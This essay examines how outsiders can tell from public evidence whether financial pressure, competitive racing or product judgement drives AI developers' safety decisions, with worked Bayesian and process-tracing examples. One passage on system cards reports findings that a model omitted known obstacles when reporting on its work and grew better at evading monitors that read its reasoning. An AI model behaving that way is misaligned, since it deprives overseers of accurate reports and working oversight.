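# Inferring financial pressure on AI safety decisions from public evidence

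## Financial pressure, safety decisions and what outsiders can see

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a new version of its most advanced AI model. Its rival Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 eight days earlier and was two days away from its stock market debut. OpenAI was raising money at the time, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), and in late September it had held back the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. The timing is consistent with OpenAI wanting a launch to show its investors, but doesn't prove it.

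Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models among the most capable in existence. Observers often claim that one of them released a model early, thinned its safety documents or changed a principle because it needed money. Such claims attribute a safety decision to financial pressure. A safety decision is a choice about testing, safeguards, disclosure, usage rules, safety staff or release that changes the risk a model poses. Financial pressure is a need for cash, revenue, a higher valuation or lower costs that makes a company decide differently than it would if its finances were stronger. If a company badly needs money but would have made the same choice without that need, financial pressure did not cause the choice.

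Two motives other than financial pressure could also explain a safety decision. Competitive racing means acting sooner or with less care because a rival might otherwise gain a lead, whatever the state of the company's own finances. Product reasoning means deciding on whether the product is ready, useful, wanted and safe enough in the company's own judgement. All three motives fit the Astra release reasonably well. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI made the product case that the model does better on demanding tasks and costs less to use because it produces less text. OpenAI also announced that Astra had beaten Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, which is consistent with racing. The funding round is consistent with financial pressure.

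Anthropic is open to the same suspicion. It launched Fable 5.2 one day before its executives began a tour to sell its share offering to investors, according to IT Masters Mag's *Anthropic presenta Claude 5.2 a días de una IPO histórica*. But Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, said the company had tested the new models for longer than before and with new kinds of evaluation. "Pacing is not like pausing," she said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

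### The safety decisions at issue

The most visible safety decision is whether to release or delay a model. OpenAI, for example, delayed and then dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. Before that decision, a developer chooses how long to test the model, which limits the faults it can find.

Safeguards are technical barriers around a model, such as classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. They can be the main difference between two products. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards for cybersecurity and life-science work. Usage rules set who may use a model and for what. For example, Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations it has vetted.

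Developers disclose safety information mainly in the system card (some call it a model card), a document published with a model that reports its safety tests and safeguards. A card can include findings that reflect badly on the product. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that the new Astra was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI also reported that this was its first public release to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. Such levels are part of a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A developer in a hurry can publish a card late or with little detail, which makes it harder for outsiders to catch what the company missed.

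Staffing is the least visible of these choices from outside. It covers how many people work on safety, how much computing power they get and whether anyone listens to them.

Government action can cause changes that look like company decisions. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable and Mythos over safety concerns, then lifted the limits on Fable after Anthropic added classifiers. Someone who saw only the wider access afterwards could easily think Anthropic had loosened restrictions for commercial reasons.

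### The financial terms

Outsiders can easily infer the wrong motive for a safety decision if they misread a company's finances. Revenue is what a company earned from customers over a stated period. Run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, often the latest month times twelve. If an invented developer, Larkspur, sells $100 million of services in January and grows by 20% a month, it sells $743 million in December. Its run rate is then $8.9 billion, but its revenue for the year is just under $4 billion. Both figures are correct, and the difference between the two measures explains how Anthropic could have a run rate of $47 billion in May 2026, as reported in Fortune (2026), and book $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of the year.

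An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business, such as staff and computing, exceed revenue. Net loss also counts everything else, including interest, tax and changes in the value of financial contracts. Cash burn is the amount by which money going out exceeds money coming in. These measures can differ widely. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). thezvi puts its cash flow over the same six months at plus $3.9 billion, which means it burned no cash.

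Most of that net loss came from the rise in Anthropic's own value. Young companies often raise money with convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends Larkspur $1 billion on a note that converts into 5% of the company, when the company is worth $20 billion. The note is worth about what the investor paid for it. A year later Larkspur is worth $200 billion, and the same note converts into shares worth $10 billion. Until the investor converts, the note is a debt. If Larkspur records it at fair value (an estimate of what the note would sell for today), it must raise the debt on its books from $1 billion to $10 billion. The $9 billion difference is recorded as a loss, although Larkspur has paid out no cash. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears.

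The loss is partly real, because Larkspur's other owners gave up 5% of the company for far less than that stake turned out to be worth. But the loss gives no reason to rush a model's release. The rule also works in reverse, so a company whose value collapses can record a gain on its notes.

Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over $80 billion* (2026) reported that Anthropic's charge of this kind came to about $72 billion, while it spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Yet Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) attributed the loss largely to the cost of data-centre computing, and a reader who believed that would think Anthropic was desperate for cash.

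A valuation is the price investors put on a whole company, roughly the price of one share times the number of shares, not money the company has. A private company gets its valuation from a funding round, in which it sells new shares or notes to chosen investors. The price determines how much of the company they get for their money. If Larkspur raises $10 billion when investors value it at $190 billion beforehand, the new investors own 5%, but if the earlier value is $90 billion, they own 10%. So a company about to raise money has a reason to want good news first.

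An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Anthropic (2026) priced its offering at $83 a share for 980 million shares. The company sold about 956 million of these, raising roughly $79 billion before costs, and existing shareholders sold the other 24 million. Valuations can change a lot around an IPO. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers' estimates fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to $1.2 or $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. Anthropic closed its first day of trading at a valuation of $1.8 trillion, counting all shares that could be issued under existing rights.

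### Four kinds of financial pressure

The simplest kind of financial pressure is a shortage of cash, in which the company will be unable to pay its bills unless new money arrives. Anyone who knows the cash balance and the monthly burn can divide the first by the second to work out when the money will run out. A developer with five months of money left has a strong reason to launch in month three.

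A company with plenty of money can still be under pressure to grow. One source of this pressure is the compute commitment, a contract to buy computing capacity in future years, which the company must often pay for whether or not it uses the capacity. In this example, set some years later, Larkspur has $60 billion in the bank, steeply rising compute commitments, and other costs that stay at $12 billion a year. The table shows its cash if revenue doubles every year and if revenue grows by 25% a year (all figures are invented and in billions of dollars).

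| Year | Compute bill | Revenue, doubling | Cash at year end | Revenue, growing 25% | Cash at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 58 | 20 | 58 |
| 2 | 25 | 40 | 61 | 25 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 80 | 84 | 31 | 20 |
| 4 | 70 | 160 | 162 | 39 | −23 |

In year 1 Larkspur burns $2 billion of its $60 billion, a rate it could sustain for thirty years. It could delay a model for six months without missing a payment. But it signed its contracts expecting to double, and if the delay sends customers to a rival and growth drops to the slower path, the money runs out in year 4, so its managers have reason to worry in year 1. They also have options that a poor company lacks, such as borrowing, reselling spare capacity or raising money while the balance still looks healthy, so the financial pressure on any single launch date may be fairly weak.

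Real financial commitments are hard to add up. For Anthropic alone, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reports at least $265.6 billion in fixed or guaranteed minimum payments through June 2030. Business Today's figures, which include leases and run to 2045, total more than $900 billion.

The need for growth can also come from a company's valuation. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies, calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40% to 50% of it left after the direct costs of serving customers, to justify investors' $965 billion valuation. A company valued this highly can disappoint its investors even while growing very fast. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, but Reuters found that some investors were disappointed because revenue had more than doubled in the previous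 quarter.

Dependence on one customer, investor or supplier differs from other financial pressure because it gives a particular outsider leverage over the company. Amazon has simultaneously been a major backer of Anthropic, the holder of $6.2 billion of its convertible debt and a supplier of its computing. Anthropic has also warned investors that it relies heavily on a fairly small number of customers and sales channels. If such dependence influences a safety decision, usage rules are a likely place to look for evidence, since a large customer may want something the rules forbid. The company usually has some leverage too, because a supplier that has lent it billions does not want it to fail. The supplier may also fear the scandal of an unsafe release.

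Cost-cutting affects safety work directly because testing takes staff time and computing power. The company can't sell the computing time it uses for testing or spend it on training the next model. Even a profitable company with modest growth targets can decide that its safety team is too expensive. But a company can also find a cheaper way to run the same tests, so a smaller budget does not prove that it tests less.

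### What outsiders can see, and what they cannot

Outsiders can see dates, published documents, public statements and official filings. The filings hold the best financial information but tend to arrive late. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The public could not read the S-1 until 26 October. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 between those dates. Anyone arguing in September that financial pressure had rushed the model had to rely on press accounts of the draft, such as Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, or on limited information in other companies' documents.

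The limited public evidence is still useful. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon's quarterly report listed $8 billion of investment in Anthropic's convertible notes. They also found that CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, announced in a press release a deal with Anthropic reported at $6.8 billion, but did not include it in any of its securities filings.

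Companies sometimes come close to describing the pressure themselves. Anthropic's S-1 has 93 pages of risk factors, the warnings to investors that securities law requires, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In them, Anthropic concedes that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. IT Masters Mag reports that the company also points to the tension between safety and commercial and competitive pressure. These admissions are useful evidence that the conflict exists, but weak evidence about any particular release, because lawyers write risk factors to cover whatever might go wrong. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risk factors are normal.

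Outsiders do not normally see a company's deliberations, drafts or rejected options. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that OpenAI put off its IPO to address safety concerns. Anyone can check that he said it and that the listing slipped to 2027, but there is no public record of whether bankers had also advised waiting for a better market. Outsiders can read GPT-6.2 Astra's system card and count the days since Anthropic's launch, but they cannot tell whether anyone at OpenAI argued for a December release, or what answer they got.

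Former staff can describe some of what outsiders can't see. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in 2026 and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He criticised its reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Both accounts could be accurate, and neither explains why the company moves at the pace it does. Iterative deployment is a view about how to build products, and the sprinting could reflect competition, but a need for money could be behind either.

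## Why financial, competitive and product motives predict the same decisions

Suppose that Larkspur, the invented developer, planned twelve weeks of safety tests for a new model but released it after four. Its cash was running low, a rival called Tansy had just launched a better model, and Larkspur's engineers thought their own was ready. Any of these facts could explain why Larkspur cut testing by eight weeks.

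Any claim that a motive mattered is a claim about a hypothetical situation. Financial pressure mattered if Larkspur would have decided differently with looser finances but the same rivals and product. The right comparison is with a Larkspur that has years of cash and no funding round ahead, but faces the same launch by Tansy and has the same test results.

Rivalry mattered if Larkspur, with the same finances and product, would have tested for longer had Tansy been a year behind. Product reasoning mattered if Larkspur would have tested a less reliable or more dangerous model for longer, given the same finances and rivals. Almost every decision passes this second test, because even a desperate company would hesitate to sell a model that doesn't work. It is more useful to ask whether product reasoning was enough alone, meaning that Larkspur would still have stopped testing after four weeks if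 it had had plenty of money and no close rival.

Nobody can rerun a safety decision without the financial pressure to see whether it would have been different. In other industries, researchers get closer by following many companies as their finances change. *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* (Cohn and Deryugina, 2018) found that spills rose relative to a control group after a company suffered a financial setback. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge, 2023) found that excess water pollution rose by 50% as companies neared bankruptcy. Outsiders have no control group for frontier AI developers, because there are only a handful and they mostly face the same rivals.

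### How one motive acts through another

In the simplest case of racing, Tansy's launch makes Larkspur's managers fear losing their technical lead, so they cut the tests. They would do the same even if the company had plenty of money.

But Tansy's launch also takes customers from Larkspur, which then loses sales, runs short of cash and shortens its tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the start of this path, warning that a developer who delays a release for testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals. Here the decision passes the tests for both finance and rivalry, because Larkspur would have kept testing if it had been rich enough to absorb the lost sales, or if Tansy had launched nothing. Larkspur was not racing in the strict sense, because its hurry depended on its finances. From outside, though, both paths look like a rival's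 launch followed by a rushed release.

Financial need can also create a competitive motive. Suppose Larkspur needs to raise $10 billion and investors pay more for a company in the lead, so it hurries to overtake Tansy before the funding round. Its managers may talk to staff only about beating Tansy, even though they would have waited if investors had already committed the money.

Racing can also cause financial pressure years later. Larkspur might sign large compute commitments to keep up with Tansy, then have to launch two years later to pay the bills, when no rival is threatening it. Financial pressure explains the launch, but that pressure came from contracts Larkspur signed because it was racing. A claim about motive therefore has to specify which decision it is about.

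Sometimes the motives have a common cause. A technical advance could make Larkspur's model ready to release, excite its investors and bring Tansy close to a similar model, all in the same month. An observer would then find evidence for all three motives even if only one affected the release.

Some authors treat financial and competitive pressure as a single cause. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, attributes the priority that organisations give to speed to "commercial incentives and competitive pressures". Combining the two is reasonable in a study of how ethical oversight loses influence, but the combined explanation can't support a claim that a particular company needed the money.

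### Where the predictions differ

The three motives would lead to different decisions in some situations. The table lists what an observer would expect to see if each were the main motive.

| Situation | Financial pressure | Competitive racing | Product reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival launches while the company has ample cash | Plans barely change | The company brings its release forward or shortens tests | Plans change only if the launch reveals something about what users need |
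| Revenue misses its target and no rival has moved | The company launches sooner, loosens usage rules or cuts costs | Plans barely change | The company fixes whatever put customers off |
| The company has just raised money | The hurry eases | The hurry continues, and the money may buy more speed | The schedule still follows the state of the product |
| The company cuts projects | It cuts what costs most and earns least soon, even research that might win the race | It cuts what doesn't help it get ahead, even if profitable | It cuts what works badly or few people want |
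| Staff find a defect just before release | The company resists a delay that would cost it revenue or funding | The company resists a delay that would let a rival get ahead | The company delays if the defect is serious by its own standards |

Each of these signs only makes one motive more likely than another. For instance, a company with ample cash may still need to grow, so it may react to a rival's launch because it worries about paying its future compute bills.

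A revenue shortfall at a company with no close rival makes it easier to distinguish financial motives from competitive ones, but such cases are rare because companies that fall behind technically tend to lose sales too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that participants make more unsafe choices when they are behind. If real developers behave the same way, competitive pressure to take risks will be strongest in the companies most likely to have disappointing revenue.

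A company's behavior after a funding round can provide good evidence of earlier financial pressure, but it can't easily rule that pressure out. If Larkspur lengthens its tests as soon as the money arrives, that is good evidence that it had been short of money, unless it slowed down only because a launch was over. If it keeps hurrying, financial pressure may still be the reason, because investors who paid a high price expect fast growth.

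Both financial pressure and a race with competitors could lead a company to cut safety staff, so it helps to look at what else it cut. If Larkspur also cancels expensive research that might have put it ahead of its rival Tansy in three years, financial pressure is the better explanation. Racing is the better explanation if Larkspur closes a profitable side product and moves that product's engineers to its next big model.

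A company's decision to delay a launch to fix a defect is some evidence that it acted for product reasons. But the company may still be under financial pressure, since a faulty launch can lose more customers than a late one.

### Why a decision may not divide into shares

Some observers go further and ask how much of a decision was due to money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a worked example of why such a question may have no single answer, although the two forces in the example are not finance and racing.

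Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three companies developing AI that will eventually surpass human experts. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on research into stronger models. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize in what Gan calls the contest. It also adds to a shared hazard, the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three companies' stakes, but each company takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

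A company in the model accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan calls the minimum reduction the hurdle, and for racing companies it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies (3), r is the monthly rate at which they discount future gains (0.25%), κ measures how much arriving a month earlier improves the odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). The hurdle comes to 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Removing the contest sets κ to zero and leaves 0.75%. Removing the shared hazard, so that each company counts all the danger it adds, divides the whole hurdle by three and leaves 2.75%. If a common rule binds all three companies, both forces vanish and only r remains.

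| Forces at work | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared hazard | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, so the contest seems to account for 63 of the 69 points, or 91%. If the shared hazard is removed first, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The results differ by order because the shared hazard triples the effect of everything that rewards speed, including the contest. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65%. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed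 instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second and 44% on average.

These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements of real companies. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model's companies would spend half their computing power on research, and took the main risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, customer revenue does not count towards a company's payoff, and no company can run out of money. The 65% therefore separates the effect of the contest from that of the shared hazard, but it is not evidence about the relative influence of financial pressure and racing.

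The same arithmetic can apply to finance and racing, however. Suppose the cash shortage alone would have cut one week from Larkspur's tests and Tansy's launch alone would have cut two, but together they cut eight. Removing the shortage first reduces the loss from eight weeks to two, so money seems to explain 75% of the cut. Removing Tansy first reduces the loss to one week, so money seems to explain only 12.5%. The average, about 44%, is what economists call a Shapley value. It is a reasonable way to split the total, but it doesn't show that the managers themselves gave money 44% of the weight. The original counterfactual question still has a definite answer, which is that with looser finances and the same rival, Larkspur would have tested for ten weeks instead of four.

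Suppose either financial or competitive pressure alone would have cut all eight weeks. Larkspur would then have made the same cut with more money or without rivals, even though the two pressures together caused it. An observer who checked only one motive at a time might therefore wrongly attribute the cut to product reasoning. Only a comparison with a Larkspur that had both ample money and no nearby rival would reveal the mistake.

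### How the need to survive can strengthen racing

The invented pressures at Larkspur have a greater effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that something similar happens at real AI start-ups. The argument draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company can fail because its business earns too little or because an accident brings legal claims it can't pay. Owners of a failed company lose its future profits as well as its present assets, so they have a strong reason to keep it in business. They may take more care than the owners of a financially secure company if legal claims are the main threat, but they take less if the main threat is poor profits, because spending on precautions brings failure closer.

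Trout thinks poor profits are the greater worry at AI start-ups that are losing large sums. A start-up that stops growing can lose its investors, and must then close or sell itself to owners who will push harder for growth. Its managers therefore worry more about falling behind rivals than about a rare catastrophe. They want to survive as well as win, and both motives make them less careful about catastrophic risks. If this is right, a poor developer should shorten its tests more than a rich one in response to the same launch by a rival.

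The argument is plausible for a company with only months of cash left, but it applies less well to one that can pay its bills easily. Trout wrote before Anthropic's positive cash flow and IPO in 2026. The underlying model assumes that a company's profits cluster around one likely value. A make-or-break launch has two likely results, success and failure, and Trout acknowledges that care may then not fall steadily as a company gets poorer. Trout favours compulsory insurance for AI developers and works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

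### When profit favours safety

Financial pressure doesn't necessarily reduce safety, because customers may pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve travellers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the agencies can all pay for extra safety training.

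Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer costly accidents can take business from the others. The provider may spend too little, because its training makes every agency's chatbot safer but it recovers only part of the benefit through the access fees it negotiates. A frontier developer that sells its model to other businesses is in the provider's position.

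Tsoy also finds an opposing effect. Tougher competition lowers the agencies' profits and so their ability to invest in safety, which is another way competition can affect safety through finance. The provider invests more in safety when agencies pay by subscription than when they pay for each piece of text the AI processes, so a company's safety spending can change with its pricing even if its rivals stay the same. But Tsoy's model covers frequent, lower-impact errors, not catastrophes, and its main version has only one provider, so it doesn't include a race between frontier developers.

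Other authors accept, with reservations, that safety can be profitable. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, grants that companies may profit from safe AI if the market or the fear of costly regulation demands it, but thinks racing may distort how they weigh costs and benefits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also concedes that legal liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can keep competition from reducing safety.

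The commercial incentive to reduce a risk depends heavily on the type of risk. Customers notice when a model invents facts, and Trout notes that such errors slow the adoption of AI in core financial work, so a company that solved the problem would gain a substantial advantage. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people. Trout cites press reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence that they neglect such disasters, but developers racing each other could rush their tests even if they had plenty of money.

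A developer that needs revenue might spend more on preventing invented facts and less on checking whether its model could help someone build a weapon. Its total safety budget could stay the same, so anyone who looked only at the total would miss the change.

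## How to weigh a piece of evidence about motive

Outsiders can weigh evidence about Larkspur's motive by asking how well each possible motive predicts it. Suppose a developer racing its rivals would bring a release forward after a rival's launch six times in ten, and a developer under financial pressure would do so three times in ten. The earlier release is then twice as probable under racing as under financial pressure. The ratio of these two probabilities, here 2, is called the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't favor either motive, however suspicious it looks.

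Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. An observer who had thought racing and financial pressure equally likely should now think racing twice as likely as financial pressure.

Political scientists use this rule in process tracing, which explains a single event by testing rival explanations against detailed evidence. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, point out that the rule works for unique events, so it suits an industry with only a handful of frontier developers. They also recommend comparing an explanation with named rivals, not just with the possibility that it is false. In their example, detectives find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove proves a lot if the only other suspect is a stranger to A, but little if that suspect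 is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. Similarly, a rushed release is decent evidence of financial pressure if the only alternative is product reasoning, but poor evidence if the alternative is racing.

### A worked example

Suppose Larkspur brings a release forward after Tansy launches a model. An observer wants to know Larkspur's main motive, and later learns that Larkspur also deferred a project that would have earned revenue. The numbers in the table are invented.

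| | Financial pressure | Competitive racing | Product reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence beforehand (the prior) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the earlier release | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Prior times probability | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Confidence after the earlier release | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Probability of the deferred project | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Confidence after both | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

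The three products in the third row add up to 0.36, and dividing each by 0.36 gives the fourth row. The observer then repeats the process, starting from the fourth row. The deferral is evidence against financial pressure because a company that needs money would normally protect a project that earns it.

The earlier release fits financial pressure reasonably well but fits racing better, so it lowers the observer's confidence in a financial motive from 0.30 to 0.25. Bennett (2014) calls this result counterintuitive in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, and people who describe evidence as "consistent with" a financial motive often overlook it.

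There is a real case similar to the invented deferral. On 1 December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, an order to drop other work and improve ChatGPT. *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that he told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents. Advertising earns revenue, so delaying it points towards racing, as in Larkspur's case. The strength of this evidence depends on how soon the advertising would have brought in money.

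### How much the inputs matter

The next table gives the final confidence in each motive when the observer starts from different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Financial pressure | Competitive racing | Product reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Equal priors | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Priors of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Original priors, but the deferred project was expensive and years from earning anything | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
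| Priors of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the expensive project | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

In the last two rows, a company under financial pressure has a 0.6 probability of deferring the project, because that saves cash. Racing remains the leading explanation after either change alone, but financial pressure replaces it when both are made. So two observers can read the same news and reach opposite conclusions without either making an arithmetic error.

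The original evidence was not very strong. The two items together favour racing over financial pressure by a ratio of 6 (2 times 3), whereas Fairfield and Charman suggest reserving the word "decisive" for a ratio of about 1,000.

They also warn that the probability of each new item must account for the items already counted. If Larkspur needed extra engineers to launch early, it had to take them from some other project whatever its motive. The deferral might then have a probability of 0.7 if Larkspur was racing and 0.6 under each of the other two explanations, and confidence in racing would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70.

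A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the motives as mutually exclusive, so any support for racing counts against the others. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare" in social science. Bennett gives the example of a sneeze, which could come from an allergy, a cold, bright light or any combination of them, so finding a bright light doesn't rule out a cold.

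The original case leaves out a fourth explanation, in which Larkspur would have kept its schedule either if it had had more money or if Tansy had launched nothing. Suppose this joint explanation has a prior of 0.3, and the other three have priors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose also that it makes the earlier release as probable as racing does (0.6) and the deferral a little less probable than racing does (0.4). The posterior probability is then 0.06 for financial pressure alone and 0.36 for the joint explanation, so the probability that more money would have changed the decision is 0.42. Most of that probability is missing from the three-way calculation.

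Fairfield and Charman would sort the possible mixes of two motives into five mutually exclusive grades, from predominantly one, through equal, to predominantly the other. They concede that the line between "mostly" and "predominantly" is hard to draw. For safety decisions, it seems cleaner to define the explanations with counterfactual questions, as in the four-way example, because more money either would or would not have changed the choice.

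Scholars disagree about whether to write down numbers. Bennett reports the objection that they convey false precision, and Fairfield and Charman accept that they involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". But the numbers show where two people disagree. They may disagree about how often developers are short of money, or about whether a developer short of money would ever defer advertising. The second disagreement is much easier to settle with evidence. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, defend the method against later doubts about whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

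### The four tests of process tracing

Many researchers sort evidence into four tests instead of using numbers. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes these tests, building on earlier work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The table shows how each test would change the confidence of an observer who starts at 0.40. The probabilities for the smoking-gun test come from an illustration by Bennett, and the others are invented.

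| Test | Probability of the evidence if the claim is true | If it is false | Confidence if the evidence turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

A straw in the wind is a piece of evidence that changes confidence only slightly. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra during a funding round is this kind of evidence for financial pressure, because the company might easily have released the model in the same month for other reasons.

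A claim must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing adds little support. Suppose someone claims that Anthropic rushed Fable 5.2 because it was running out of cash. By thezvi's figures, more money came into Anthropic than went out in the first half of 2026, so the claim fails unless the company's position worsened sharply after June. A claim that Anthropic wanted good news for its IPO passes, since the launch came a day before the investor tour, but the same claim would pass for plenty of launches that had no such motive.

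A smoking gun strongly supports a claim, but its absence barely weakens the claim. The nearest public example is a 2017 journal entry by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote it during discussions about creating a for-profit subsidiary, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses co-founder on billions in OpenAI trial* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's lawyers questioned him about the entry in court in 2026. The entry comes close to a smoking gun for the claim that Brockman was thinking about his own wealth while OpenAI considered its structure. It is at most a straw in the wind for the claim that OpenAI's need for money shortened a safety test years later. The trial was also a poor place to look for evidence of the second claim, because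 the judge told the parties, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," as Fortune (2026) reported.

Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. For the Astra release, an example would be a board paper with a longer schedule if the funding round closed early and a shorter one if it didn't, with both schedules assuming the same Anthropic launch date. The directors would then have recorded what they would do under different funding. Collier notes that such evidence is rare and that researchers usually have to combine several tests. He teaches the method with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about a dead racehorse trainer. Hoop tests clear two suspects, including the trainer himself, and several weaker clues point to the horse. The method works only if the list of suspects is complete, and for a safety decision that list must include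 money and rivalry acting together.

Most public evidence about AI companies is useful only for the two weaker tests. Release dates, system cards and press statements are usually straws in the wind, while financial filings can settle many hoop tests. A smoking gun nearly always has to be internal evidence that gives the reason for a decision, such as an email or minutes disclosed in a lawsuit, sworn testimony, or a leaked memo. A contract that made a large payment depend on a launch date could also be a smoking gun if the company then cut its tests to meet the date. Meeting the doubly decisive standard would probably take several such documents, covering rivals and the state of the product as well as money. The lack of a smoking gun is only weak evidence against financial pressure, since outsiders see so few internal papers.

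The names of the tests can make evidence sound stronger than it is. Bennett now regrets writing that a claim must pass a hoop test to survive and that a smoking gun is enough to confirm it, because no evidence makes an explanation certain or impossible. Fairfield and Charman would drop the four categories and estimate likelihoods directly. They consider the likelihood ratio in Bennett's smoking-gun example, which is only 4, too weak for the name. The categories are still a useful reminder to ask what a missing piece of evidence would mean.

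### Errors in collecting the evidence

Someone who already suspects a company can easily collect only the cases that fit. Suppose Larkspur has released twenty models, eight of them within a month of raising money. It shortened the tests for six of those eight and for nine of the other twelve. The rate is 75% in both groups, so a shortened test is no evidence of whether Larkspur was raising money, though the six cases would look damning on their own.

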